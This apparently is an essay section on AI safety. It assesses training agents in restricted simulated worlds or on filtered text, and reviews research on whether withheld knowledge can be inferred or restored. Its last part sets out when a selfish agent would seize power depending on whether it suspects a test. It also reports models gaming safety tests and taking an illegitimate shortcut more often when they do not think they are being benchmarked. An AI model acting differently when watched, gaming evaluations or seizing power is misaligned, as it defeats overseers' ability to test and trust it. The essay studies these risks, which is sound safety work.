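Sutton has gone in another direction. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that he left Keen, programmer John Carmack's AI company, in July 2026 to start a laboratory for AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. He and his cofounder, Khurram Javed, call synthetic data "a big mistake" in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with Sequoia Capital, which backed Silver.

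Their reason is what they call the big world hypothesis. The real world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it and has to keep updating its approximations. If the moods of simulated villagers depend on a dozen variables, for example, a good enough agent will eventually predict them almost perfectly. From then on it gets no practice at dealing with people it can't predict, which is the only kind it would meet outside the simulation.

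This is a serious problem for any plan that moves a finished agent out of its world, as the later version of the simbox plan does. It is less serious for Cannell, who would mostly keep the design and retrain it. Even so, a small world could favour the wrong designs. A design that learns quickly and then stops learning might do best in a village whose rules never change, but do badly in a world that keeps presenting new situations.

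A designer could partly answer Sutton by filling the world with other learners, as in XLand, so that part of it keeps changing. But real people bring in ideas from everything else they do, and a simbox has to keep most of those ideas out.

### What a laboratory gives up

The strongest systems of late 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, all start from modern text. Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that progress from imitating human data was slowing. Even if they were right, laboratories also use reinforcement learning to improve a model after pretraining it on text, which is close to how AlphaProof was trained. A company that gives up modern text therefore loses a large head start, and its rivals can still use any method it uses.

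How long the laboratory stays behind depends on the plan. Cannell's final system trains with full access to modern knowledge, so the main drawback is delay. Three years of experiments is a long delay in a field where language models went from failing early in NetHack to winning it in less than two years. The design that learns best from life in a village also may not be the one that learns best from text, in which case the final run could start behind as well.

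The restriction would be a much greater disadvantage if a company kept it in place after release. Customers use AI to write software, read contracts and answer medical questions, and an agent that knows nothing about computers can't fix a program. The company could make the agent more useful by giving it modern knowledge, but each addition would make the restriction less complete.

Starting from experience alone would be least burdensome for a company like Ineffable Intelligence, which already plans to train without human data. It would have to run its N experiments in simulation anyway, so Cannell's figure of N + 1 is about right for it, provided it was willing to keep computers out of the simulated world and give up some of the discoveries its investors hope for. Any other laboratory would have to do all the simulated runs on top of its existing work. A rule that bound every company equally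 would remove the competitive disadvantage but not the delay, and it would be hard to enforce across countries.

Developers who can't afford any of this can keep most modern text and remove only the documents about dangerous subjects, which is much cheaper.

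## Whether an agent could work out what was withheld

Removing dangerous documents or leaving computers out of a simulated village does little good if an agent can work out the missing knowledge from what remains. How likely an agent is to do so depends on the kind of knowledge.

### Laws, particular facts and general methods

An agent can discover any law of nature that its world shares with ours. If a fantasy kingdom has realistic planets, an agent that charts them carefully could find that gravity weakens with the square of distance. But a block world like Minecraft's holds no evidence about nuclear physics, because its blocks have no atoms and it has nothing like the uranium salts that fogged Henri Becquerel's photographic plates in 1896. An agent there could still imagine atoms, as some ancient Greeks did, and even that splitting them releases energy, but it would have no reason to prefer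 this idea to countless others.

Bayes' rule makes the point exact. For a hypothesis H and observations D,

P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) / P(D).

Let H be the hypothesis that uranium can sustain a chain reaction in our world, and let D be the agent's observations of the block world. If the block world would look the same whether or not H is true, then P(D | H) equals P(D), and the agent's belief in H stays where it started, however long it reasons about D.

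Facts particular to our world include who builds AI and how they would shut it down. No law of nature implies that a company called OpenAI exists. But people design the agent's world, and it can reveal their habits. Suppose the villagers have eight fingers but count in tens, and keep a seven-day week although nothing in their sky repeats every seven days. An agent that already suspected a designer might guess that the designer has ten fingers. It still wouldn't know the designer's name or address, and a careful designer could remove the counting clue by having the villagers count in eights.

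An agent could discover general methods such as logic, arithmetic and algorithms in any world that has things to count. Designers can't remove arithmetic from such a world by leaving out the word "computation". Around 300 BCE, Euclid described a way to find the largest number that divides two others exactly. For 48 and 18, dividing the larger by the smaller leaves a remainder of 12. Dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves nothing, so the answer is 6. A shepherd could discover this method with a pile of pebbles, and it is an algorithm in the modern sense.

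Most dangerous skills require both reasoning and specific facts about the world. Someone building a nuclear weapon needs measurements of real materials as well as mathematics. Breaking into a computer requires reasoning about programs, but also details of the software that computer runs. An agent that reinvented programming in its village would still know nothing about any real operating system.

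### How much a mind can infer from very little

The best-known case for expecting more is *That Alien Message*, a 2008 story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. Stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, and over a month and a half they transmit 4,194,304 bits, which encode a picture of another universe. Two more pictures follow at ten-year intervals. By the time the third arrives, physicists have worked out how many dimensions the other universe has and much of how its objects move. Their descendants eventually deduce the senders' psychology, persuade them to provide internet access, and have someone there mix the ingredients for self-assembling machines. This takes humanity half a billion years, or about three days of the senders' time.

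The humans in the story stand for a fast AI, and the senders for us. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that there is a limit, because one more bit can't, on average, rule out more than half of the remaining probability. At that rate, 30 bits could single out one possibility among about a billion equally likely ones. He also accepts that a bit reveals nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with, as is the case for uranium in the block world. But he argues that people come nowhere near the limit. Reaching it would take Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that requires unlimited computing power. It considers every hypothesis a computer could express, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates them all by Bayes'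 rule.

A computational physicist replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that the passage about the apple is wrong, or at least misleading. The numbers partly support this. Three frames provide three positions, enough to calculate one acceleration. Near the Earth's surface, the predictions of Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by roughly one part in a billion, which is far too little to see in a webcam picture, so the frames can't favour Einstein's. Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be under consideration, which is defensible for a mind with unlimited computing power. But an agent can't build much with a theory that it is only considering alongside a vast number of rivals.

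Cannell's village example, in which a genius born in 400 BCE probably becomes a farmer, suggests the opposite. He thinks a mind with limited computing power needs a civilisation's records to achieve much. In the comments on *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, he pointed out that the plot of Yudkowsky's story depends on the outside universe openly revealing itself, whereas information enters his simulation only once, when people build it. A critic answered that any simulation complex enough to be useful would itself suggest a designer, and that agents could find traces of the shortcuts taken to run it. Cannell replied that the agents' senses would be too coarse to detect the shortcuts. That is plausible for an agent that only looks around, but less so for one that builds instruments.

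The two disagree mainly about how much computation a mind can spend on each observation. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. A 100-bit program is only about as long as a dozen typed characters, but there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible programs of that length. Trying them all, at one operation each, would take about 130,000 times the computation that Cannell allows for 30 years of human-level thought. Each additional bit doubles the work. Scientists avoid such a search by starting from what others have found, which is why records are so valuable to them.

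So Yudkowsky and Cannell can both be right, since Yudkowsky's claim is about the limit and Cannell's is about the first AGI. In a footnote to *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Cannell grants that a superintelligence might infer the rough shape of the outer world from one short lifetime. He thinks this would take about as much computation as a whole civilisation, and that people would notice. He compares this to a superintelligent player of Atari games, which could know humanity only by imagining entire multiverses, mostly populated by aliens. The practical question is how much actual systems can infer with the computation they have.

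### A model that learned orbits

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later found the force that causes the ellipses, and his law also applies to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network would also go from predicting orbits to finding the force behind them.

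A transformer with 109 million weights was trained on ten million simulated solar systems, 20 billion tokens in all. Its input was only the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals, and it learned to predict the next ones. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² (the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, where 1 is perfect) above 0.9999. The training data contained no text, so nothing about Newton could have leaked in.

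The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet, and used software to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The software found a different nonsense formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers applied the same procedure to a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law every time.

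A model could predict its world almost perfectly without learning the law behind it. This seems reassuring for a simbox designer, but two later studies make it less so.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure partly to how the model received positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training the tokens didn't indicate that neighbouring bins were close together. Even after training, the model's internal map of space was too distorted to give reliable distances. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions the model could see.

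With 100 past positions, the model became a Kepler. The researchers could read the dimensions of each ellipse from its internal activity with an R² of about 0.998, but the force only with about 0.9. With two positions, the force rose to about 0.999 and the ellipse fell to about 0.9. The reason is that an object's acceleration follows from three successive positions:

acceleration ≈ [r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt)] / Δt²

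Suppose a planet is on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where gravity at that distance is also 1, and Δt is 0.2. Continuing in a straight line from its last two positions would put it 1.02 units to the right of the sun, but it is actually at 0.98. Dividing the difference of 0.04 by 0.2² gives 1, the strength of gravity. A model given only two positions has to compute this correction, while one given 100 can continue the curve.

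The Keplerian model, which had the longer context, predicted more accurately, so a developer who cared only about prediction would have chosen it. But a small design change was enough to produce a Newtonian model from the same kind of data. A designer therefore can't assume that a law is safely withheld just because one model didn't learn it.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) also blame the test in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They repeated the orbit experiment and found that fine-tuning damaged what the model had learned. The fine-tuned model discarded quantities that change along the orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass. They preferred to leave the model unchanged and train only a linear readout of its internal activity. On unfamiliar systems, such readouts reached correlations above 0.90 with the true values, whereas fine-tuning could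 reduce the correlation to about 0.05. Fine-tuning could also overstate what a model had learned, as on a simulated supernova, where it gave high accuracy even though the original model had failed to learn the physics.

Vafa and colleagues chose fine-tuning over a readout because a readout may find information that the model never uses. That concern is legitimate, and so is the concern that fine-tuning can miss a law the agent has learned. Both matter to anyone auditing an agent in a restricted world. A readout also works only for quantities that someone thought to look for, so nobody would have trained one for a law of magic that the designers didn't know their world contained.

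An agent may also know a law and fail to use it. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without labelling it as a force. Newton's law presumably appeared many times in the models' training data, but most of their estimates of the force at the other positions were poor. Current models are much stronger and might well do better.

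### Later discoveries from old books

Old books contain real evidence about our world, so a model trained on them has a much better chance of working out later science than an agent in an invented village. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The talkie team suggests similar tests with later inventions, including the helicopter and Turing's abstract computer.

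Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis (2026) tests whether GPT-1900, a model trained on text from before 1900, can work out the physics that followed. Some of the necessary evidence was already in print. In 1887, for example, Michelson and Morley published their failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. But GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder school science questions, so if it failed to find relativity, that would be weak evidence about whether a better model could. A success would also be hard to interpret, because modern language models wrote the answers used to fine-tune GPT-1900. If it said that light comes in packets of energy, the idea might have come from those models.

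Programming is a cleaner test because no one had written a program in a modern language by 1930. Levine and colleagues tested pairs of models of several sizes on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. One model in each pair was trained on pre-1931 text and the other on the modern web. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and a problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct.

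The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was either a one-line program, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example. The most impressive one involved a cipher. The prompt contained a function that moves each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that reverses it. If the letters are numbered from 0 to 25, the two functions are

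encode(x) = (x + 5) mod 26 and decode(x) = (x − 5) mod 26.

Here "mod 26" means starting again from 0 after 25, so encoding turns 23 into 2 and decoding turns 2 back into 23. The model copied the line and changed the plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, but with 100 attempts the model could also have succeeded by luck. A model that gets a problem right 1% of the time has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of solving it at least once in 100 attempts.

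Leakage seems a minor problem, even though some later text got into talkie's training data. A model that had seen much code would presumably have written more than one line of it. The examples are a bigger limitation, because they gave the models Python's rules. The experiment therefore tested how quickly a model can learn programming from example programs, which is much easier than inventing programming in a world without computers.

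For particular facts, the team measured talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Surprise rose after the cutoff, most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Leaked knowledge of the 1930s and 1940s probably kept surprise lower for those decades. A model of this size evidently could not use the books of 1930 to work out events later in the century.

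### Putting scattered facts together

A model trained on filtered modern text is in a different position, because hints of a missing fact may remain in thousands of harmless documents. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models can combine such hints. In one of its five tasks, the researchers invented a code name for a city and fine-tuned a model only on distances between that city and others, without identifying the city. Such distances can be enough to identify it, since Paris, for example, is the only large city about 880 kilometres from Berlin, 1,050 from Madrid and 1,100 from Rome. The model could state that the city was Paris and answer questions about it under its code name, such as what people eat there.

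The model did this without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. In other tasks, models trained on individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased, and models trained on a function's inputs and outputs could describe the function. Fine-tuning sometimes worked where putting the examples in the prompt failed. The ability was often unreliable, but GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5, which suggests that stronger models do this better.

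Leakage can't explain the result, since the code name was invented for the experiment. But the model already knew where Paris was and what people eat there, so it had to infer only that the code name referred to Paris. This resembles training on filtered text, which may lack a dangerous fact but still contain the chemistry around it. In a simbox, the surrounding knowledge would be missing too. An agent that had never heard of France could locate a city on a map from its distances to other places, but could not name it or describe its food.

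Later work has extended the finding. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) trained models on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, without any examples of their replies. GPT-4o could then name at least one of the chatbots when shown replies typical of it. The paper also cites Betley and colleagues (2025), who found that models could describe behaviour they had learned through fine-tuning, although no one had described it to them. This second result is more troubling for a simbox, because an agent may be able to work out what its training rewards. It would then know something about the people outside, and no vocabulary filter would prevent this.

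### What the mathematics of 2026 changes

Most of the models in these experiments were small or are now old, so their failures don't show the limits of AI in general. In 2026 AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, so it would be wrong to conclude from talkie's one-line programs that language models can't produce new ideas.

These systems, however, had modern knowledge to draw on, including published work on those conjectures and methods from other parts of mathematics. Their proofs show how far a strong model can go from a civilisation's records, and Cannell never denied that such records are powerful. Nobody has trained a comparably strong model on only what a village would know and asked it for new mathematics.

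A proof also requires no observations, so the record of 2026 is a reason to expect much more from an agent's reasoning about numbers and algorithms. But a block world still contains no evidence about uranium or about who runs the servers. Computing is the withheld knowledge an agent is most likely to work out, because it could in principle do so from arithmetic alone. An agent that did so would understand that one process can imitate another by following rules, and might then ask whether its own world works that way.

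## What happens when the agent is given modern knowledge

A developer will probably want the agent to do real-world work eventually, and will then teach it about computers instead of waiting for it to invent them. If training in the low-technology world gave it the general ability the proposal is meant to produce, it should learn quickly. The agents that benefited most from the restricted world would therefore stay ignorant of modern technology for the shortest time.

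This hardly matters for Cannell's final system, which is meant to have modern knowledge. It is a bigger problem for the later version of the plan, in which the tested agent itself enters the real world. A developer following that plan would want to know how much training it takes to undo the restriction, and whether an agent can learn the useful parts of modern knowledge without the dangerous parts.

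### A 1930 model learns to repair software

The clearest test so far used talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, and its modern twin. A developer with the username ricdomolm fine-tuned both to repair software and posted the resulting models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *talkie-web-coder* describes the version based on the twin, and *talkie-1930-coder* gives the same recipe for the version based on talkie. No paper seems to accompany them.

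Each model trained on 100,000 records from the SWE-smith dataset. Each record shows a coding agent working on a software problem step by step. The models learned to predict only what the agent wrote, not the computer's replies. Training took 2,016 updates on eight processors.

The test was based on SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from 2,294 real problems reported in 12 popular Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and has to fix the problem by editing the code. ricdomolm used 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked, and ran the test several times.

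| Model | Tasks solved in each run, out of 446 | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on pre-1931 text | 23, 18, 20, 23, 16 | 20.0 | 4.48% |
| Modern twin | 31, 23, 23 | 25.7 | 5.75% |

The twin solved between five and six more tasks on average. The pages give uncertainties of ±0.69 and ±1.04 percentage points, which are the standard deviations between runs. They describe how much one run differs from the next. The uncertainty of an average is smaller, and comes from dividing by the square root of the number of runs:

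0.69 / √5 ≈ 0.31 and 1.04 / √3 ≈ 0.60

The difference is 1.27 points and its standard error is √(0.31² + 0.60²), or about 0.67 points. A difference of a little under two standard errors is weak evidence with only eight runs. A simpler check gives a similar answer. Of the 56 ways to assign three of the eight results to the twin, 6 give it at least the 77 solved tasks it got, so chance alone would produce a lead at least this large about 11% of the time.

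These runs favor the modern model but don't establish that it is better or that the two are equal, since a true gap of 11 tasks would fit the results about as well as no gap at all. Around ten runs of each model would probably show whether these two differ. Those runs would not be enough to attribute a difference to the missing decades, because the pages report only one fine-tuned version of each model, and fine-tuning the same model twice can give somewhat different results.

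Both scores are also very low. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results between 71% and 82% on SWE-bench Verified for three recent models. Even a model with 1.7 billion weights, about an eighth as many as talkie, did much better than the two talkie models. ricdomolm had trained it earlier, and Featherless' *ricdomolm/mini-coder-1.7b* gives its score as 18.6%. It had four times as many training records and started from Qwen 3, a modern model with far more pretraining than either talkie model. The talkie models' low scores therefore probably have more to do with how little they had learned in general than with the date of their training text.

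A score near zero can hide a difference in ability, because if both models can fix only the simplest bugs, the modern one's additional knowledge of software hardly affects its score. But even 4% isn't trivial. Dettmers (2026) recalls an open model with eight billion weights that solved almost none of these problems when the best closed models solved about 30%.

The fine-tuning was probably small compared with talkie's earlier training. *mini-coder*, an account of the earlier models, reports that 400,000 similar records came to about 5.5 billion tokens. At that length, 100,000 records would be around 1.4 billion tokens, or roughly half a percent of the text talkie had already been trained on. When Levine and colleagues gave vintage models only a few example programs in the prompt, they fell far behind their modern twins on much shorter problems. Fine-tuning seems to have closed most of that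 gap, although the two tests are too different to compare directly.

This is moderate evidence for premise 2, that general ability doesn't depend on modern facts. A model trained without text about computers learned to repair some real software, perhaps almost as well as a model trained on such text from the start. But the result also suggests that the ignorance may not last, since a small amount of ordinary training was enough to add a working grasp of computing, one of the three kinds of withheld knowledge.

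A better experiment would fine-tune both models on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 records and compare how many each needs to reach the same score. This would measure transfer, the gain from earlier training, and show whether the old model learns as fast as the other or only catches up by 100,000 records.

### Removing only the dangerous text

Most developers who worry about dangerous knowledge want a model that can program and explain biology but can't help anyone make a pathogen, so they leave only the documents on making pathogens out of its training data.

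O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, some with such a filter and some without. They couldn't responsibly test for real weapons knowledge, so they tested for knowledge of related but fairly harmless biology instead. A language model drew up a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 scientific documents. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the project, gives its length as about 6,000 terms. The strictest version of the filter removed every document containing two or more of the terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A milder version passed suspicious documents from the final phase to a small classifier, which cleared about half of them. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

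The usual multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while guessing should score 25%. The team removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a separate version of the test, the researchers never show the model the choices together, and they check which answer it assigns the highest probability. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their general knowledge and common sense showed no clear loss.

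Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a similar experiment at Anthropic that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on dangerous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

of what the model knew beyond chance. The researchers found no significant drop in other subjects. The headline figure of a third is accurate, but the unfiltered model knew little to begin with, and two-thirds of that little survived.

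One of the filters that Chen and colleagues tried slightly increased the model's dangerous knowledge. They had compared several classifiers on documents that a language model wrote for the test, and the best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet working from written instructions. It was too expensive to run on everything, so the filter used it only to recheck documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged. Chen and colleagues suspect that the invented documents were too unlike real ones. A simbox designer who tests a leakage checker only on made-up leaks could also overestimate how well it works.

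Filtering whole documents is also crude, because a model can learn from fragments such as a single sentence about a disease in a newspaper article on farming. GPT-2 learned some French from stray phrases in English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, again as a stand-in for something dangerous, while preserving biology. A classifier used the words on both sides of each token to decide whether it was medical, since "virus" can mean an infection or malicious software. In one version, the model could see the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. The stronger version replaced them with a blank marker.

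They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights and expressed the damage as lost computation. With tokens removed, the largest model needed about 7,000 times as much computation as an unfiltered model to predict medical text equally well. With whole documents removed, it needed about 30 times as much. Both factors grew with model size, because the unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than the filtered ones. The token-filtered model tended to answer medical questions with nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are a kind of bacteria.

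All these filters remove knowledge, but they seem much less useful against bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues point to other experiments in which filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models harder to turn toxic. They suggest that a precise fact comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be rude or obey a harmful request without any special knowledge. Similarly, agents in a simbox could learn to cheat each other without any modern knowledge.

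### How much training brings the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing biology by fine-tuning their filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The fine-tuning ran for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models resisted it far better than models that had learned the material and then received a safeguard. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

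The team also fine-tuned the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which may be the more relevant test for a simbox. The models' dangerous knowledge did not change, but the added safeguards quickly stopped working, even though the articles had nothing to do with biology. A developer may therefore be able to teach an agent harmless modern facts without giving it dangerous knowledge, if the agent never had any to begin with. However, a few thousand training steps on encyclopedia articles expose a model to very little of the modern world.

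Later results make the resistance look less impressive. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training text of a model with about a billion weights, then measured how much medical text it needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. It needed 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words, after training on roughly 200,000 times as much text. Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents raised the figure only to 230,000 tokens.

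The gap between 0.10 million tokens and 300 million probably has at least two causes. First, the studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which can improve greatly as the model learns their layout and common phrases, even if it doesn't learn which drug treats which disease. O'Brien and colleagues asked about particular facts. Second, the attacks probably differed in strength. Glarou and Jaggi chose the training settings that restored each model fastest, while O'Brien and colleagues describe a single learning rate and acknowledge that a different attack might work better. Neither number is a general estimate of how long ignorance lasts.

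Glarou and Jaggi also tried a stronger method than filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The billion-weight model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as after filtering alone. It also became somewhat worse at biology, though much less than at medicine. The drawback for a simbox is that the designer has to bring the forbidden text into training in order to suppress it.

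The effect of model size depends on what is measured. Rathi and Radford's filters damaged medical ability more in larger models, but those models also needed less medical fine-tuning, as a share of their original training, to recover. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, the amount needed after document filtering fell slightly, from 0.13 million tokens for the smallest model to 0.10 million for the largest, while the amount needed after active suppression rose from 0.39 million to 2.09 million. All of these models are far smaller than leading systems, and a stronger learner might need even less text.

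Replacing real knowledge with invented falsehoods seems not to help. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite biology papers with wrong facts, then added them to the training data. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and training on the false papers often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better. If they are right, an invented chemistry that closely resembles ours could help an agent learn real chemistry.

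### When the agent can look things up

The training matters little if the agent can read the missing facts when it needs them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and tested each model with and without the relevant summary in its prompt. The filtered models had never learned the biology, but they did well with the summary because it contained the answer.

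The researchers could block this by adding circuit breaking, which is further training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous material. The combination worked when they supplied only the summaries. It failed when they fine-tuned the model and then supplied the summaries, as did every other defence they tried.

Most agents in use today can search the web. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of AI safety methods, notes that such tools can supply a capability that training never gave the model. O'Brien and colleagues reasonably reply that a person who can find a dangerous document with the agent's search tool could also find it without the agent. Their point is reassuring about malicious users, but it doesn't address Cannell's concern about what the agent itself might do once it knows where it is.

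The table shows whether the missing knowledge stayed missing in each experiment. A dash means there is no result to compare.

| Experiment and missing knowledge | At first | After light training | With documents in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *talkie-1930-coder*: programming | Largely absent | Returned in part: 4.48%, against 5.75% for the twin | A few one-line programs from examples |
| O'Brien and colleagues: hazardous biology | At chance on the stricter test | Substantial resistance over 300 million tokens | Returned: the models answered well |
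| Chen and colleagues: weapons | Reduced by a third | Left for future work | Left for future work |
| Rathi and Radford: medicine, removed by token | Near chance on two medical exams | More resistant than a model that had unlearned medicine | — |
| Glarou and Jaggi: medicine, removed by document | Reduced | Prediction of medical papers recovered after 0.10 million tokens | — |

Only the column for the start looks good in every row. It is feasible to keep knowledge out of a model's initial training. Whether it stays out depends mainly on what people later let the model read, and a model as capable as the proposal requires would make full use of that material.

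### Why a narrow cut costs less

O'Brien and colleagues discarded less than a tenth of their documents and replaced them by repeating some of the rest. Their models were still trained on modern science, conversations and computer code. Talkie was trained on almost nothing written after 1930, and a simbox agent that starts from random weights would be trained on almost no human writing at all. Unsurprisingly, the narrow filter has the smallest effect on general ability, because a model learns to read and reason from almost any good text, whereas detailed knowledge of a pathogen comes from comparatively few documents.

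Filtering out one subject also somewhat weakens a model's knowledge of related subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's billion-weight model, removing medical documents did not worsen general text prediction but made medical answers much less probable. The effect on biology answers was about a third as large. A pathogen filter would presumably weaken a model's knowledge of ordinary microbiology in the same way, which would matter to a hospital but not to most users.

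The narrow filter takes few resources partly because it covers only one kind of knowledge, dangerous technical facts, and only in the subjects someone thought to list. It leaves in information about what a computer is, which companies build AI and how they test it, so it provides none of the protection against misleading tests that was Cannell's main reason for the simbox. Chen and colleagues suggest also removing research papers that describe how an AI might deceive people or sabotage their work, which would be a small step towards Cannell's aim and would take modest resources.

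Selective removal works best for subjects that few people write about. Removing the whole idea of computing from modern text would be much harder, because web pages mention passwords, downloads and phones even in recipes and football reports. A filter strict enough to catch all of these mentions would discard a large part of the web, and the loss would be nearly as great as that from starting with old books.

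### Letting the agent work on restricted material

A developer could try to avoid the dilemma through partial release, in which the agent does useful work but sees only material that keeps the restriction intact. Mathematics is the easiest case. An agent from a medieval village could receive a statement about whole numbers and return a proof without learning anything about who was asking.

Some practical problems could be disguised to fit the agent's world. A delivery company might describe its depots as 20 villages and its lorries as carts, and ask for the shortest round trip. The distances would be real, but an agent that has never heard of our world couldn't tell which places they came from. The disguise gets harder to maintain with more jobs, because after a few thousand the agent might reasonably wonder why so many villages need such precise schedules for their carts.

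Much of the work that people pay for, such as fixing a bug in a payment system or interpreting a patient's blood test, can't be disguised because it depends on facts about computers or human biology. Someone also has to translate each job into the agent's terms and translate the answer back. If a modern AI does the translating, it can probably solve the problem as well, so the restricted agent would have to be unusually good to be worth the trouble.

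A developer can also lend the agent modern documents instead of training it on them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this for filtered models that a company runs on its own computers. The company would keep the hazardous knowledge in a separate database and open it only to users it trusts, such as a vaccine laboratory. The models' ability to use whatever is in the prompt becomes an advantage here. The developer can delete the documents when the job ends, and if the weights haven't changed and the agent has kept no notes, it is as ignorant as before. Deleting the documents wouldn't restore the ignorance of an agent that keeps learning from everything it does, as the one in the later simbox plan could.

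Lending still exposes the agent to modern knowledge for as long as the job lasts, and current agents can work on one job for a day or more. That is acceptable to a company worried about its users, because only the trusted laboratory is asking questions. But it may be too long for Cannell's purposes, since an agent might work out what it is after a single afternoon with a computer manual.

A restricted agent must also handle requests about subjects it doesn't know. Rathi and Radford trained models to decline medical questions and answer all others. The model that had never seen medical tokens declined medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think the successful model had learned to tell familiar words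 from unfamiliar ones. It could not distinguish between unfamiliar subjects, such as neurology and infectious disease, so a developer could not easily let it discuss one and decline the other.

Partial release also requires the developer to keep control of the weights, because anyone who can download a model can teach it modern knowledge. Talkie came out in April 2026, and Featherless' *ricdomolm/talkie-web-coder* (2026) dates the coding version of Talkie's twin to May 2. Within those few weeks, a single developer with eight processors had begun training models built for history to write code.

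## Whether behaviour in the restricted world can be trusted

Since an agent can pick up modern knowledge so quickly, the main benefit of its ignorance may be what developers learn about the agent before it does. Cannell wants to see how an agent treats others when it does not know that anyone outside its world is watching.

Suppose a selfish agent gets a chance to seize power. It expects to gain G if the situation is what it seems, or to lose L if the situation is a test and the judges punish it. If the agent thinks the probability of a test is p, seizing power pays when

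(1 − p)G > pL, which is the same as p < G/(G + L).

If G and L are equal, the agent behaves well whenever it thinks a test is more likely than not. If it has never imagined a test, p is 0, and it seizes power while the judges watch. A kind agent doesn't want the power, so p makes no difference to it. The judges can therefore tell the two agents apart only while p is low.

### What current models suspect

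For language models trained on the internet, p is often well above 0. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported a research lab's finding that Chinese models' awareness of being tested had risen within a few months from almost none to nearly the level of American models. The reasoning of one Chinese model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, included a statement that its scenario was probably fictional.

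A model's awareness that it is being tested can change its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes an experiment that gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, was 53%, compared with 57% without it. peralice calls the comparison tentative because the work took a couple of days and covers one environment.

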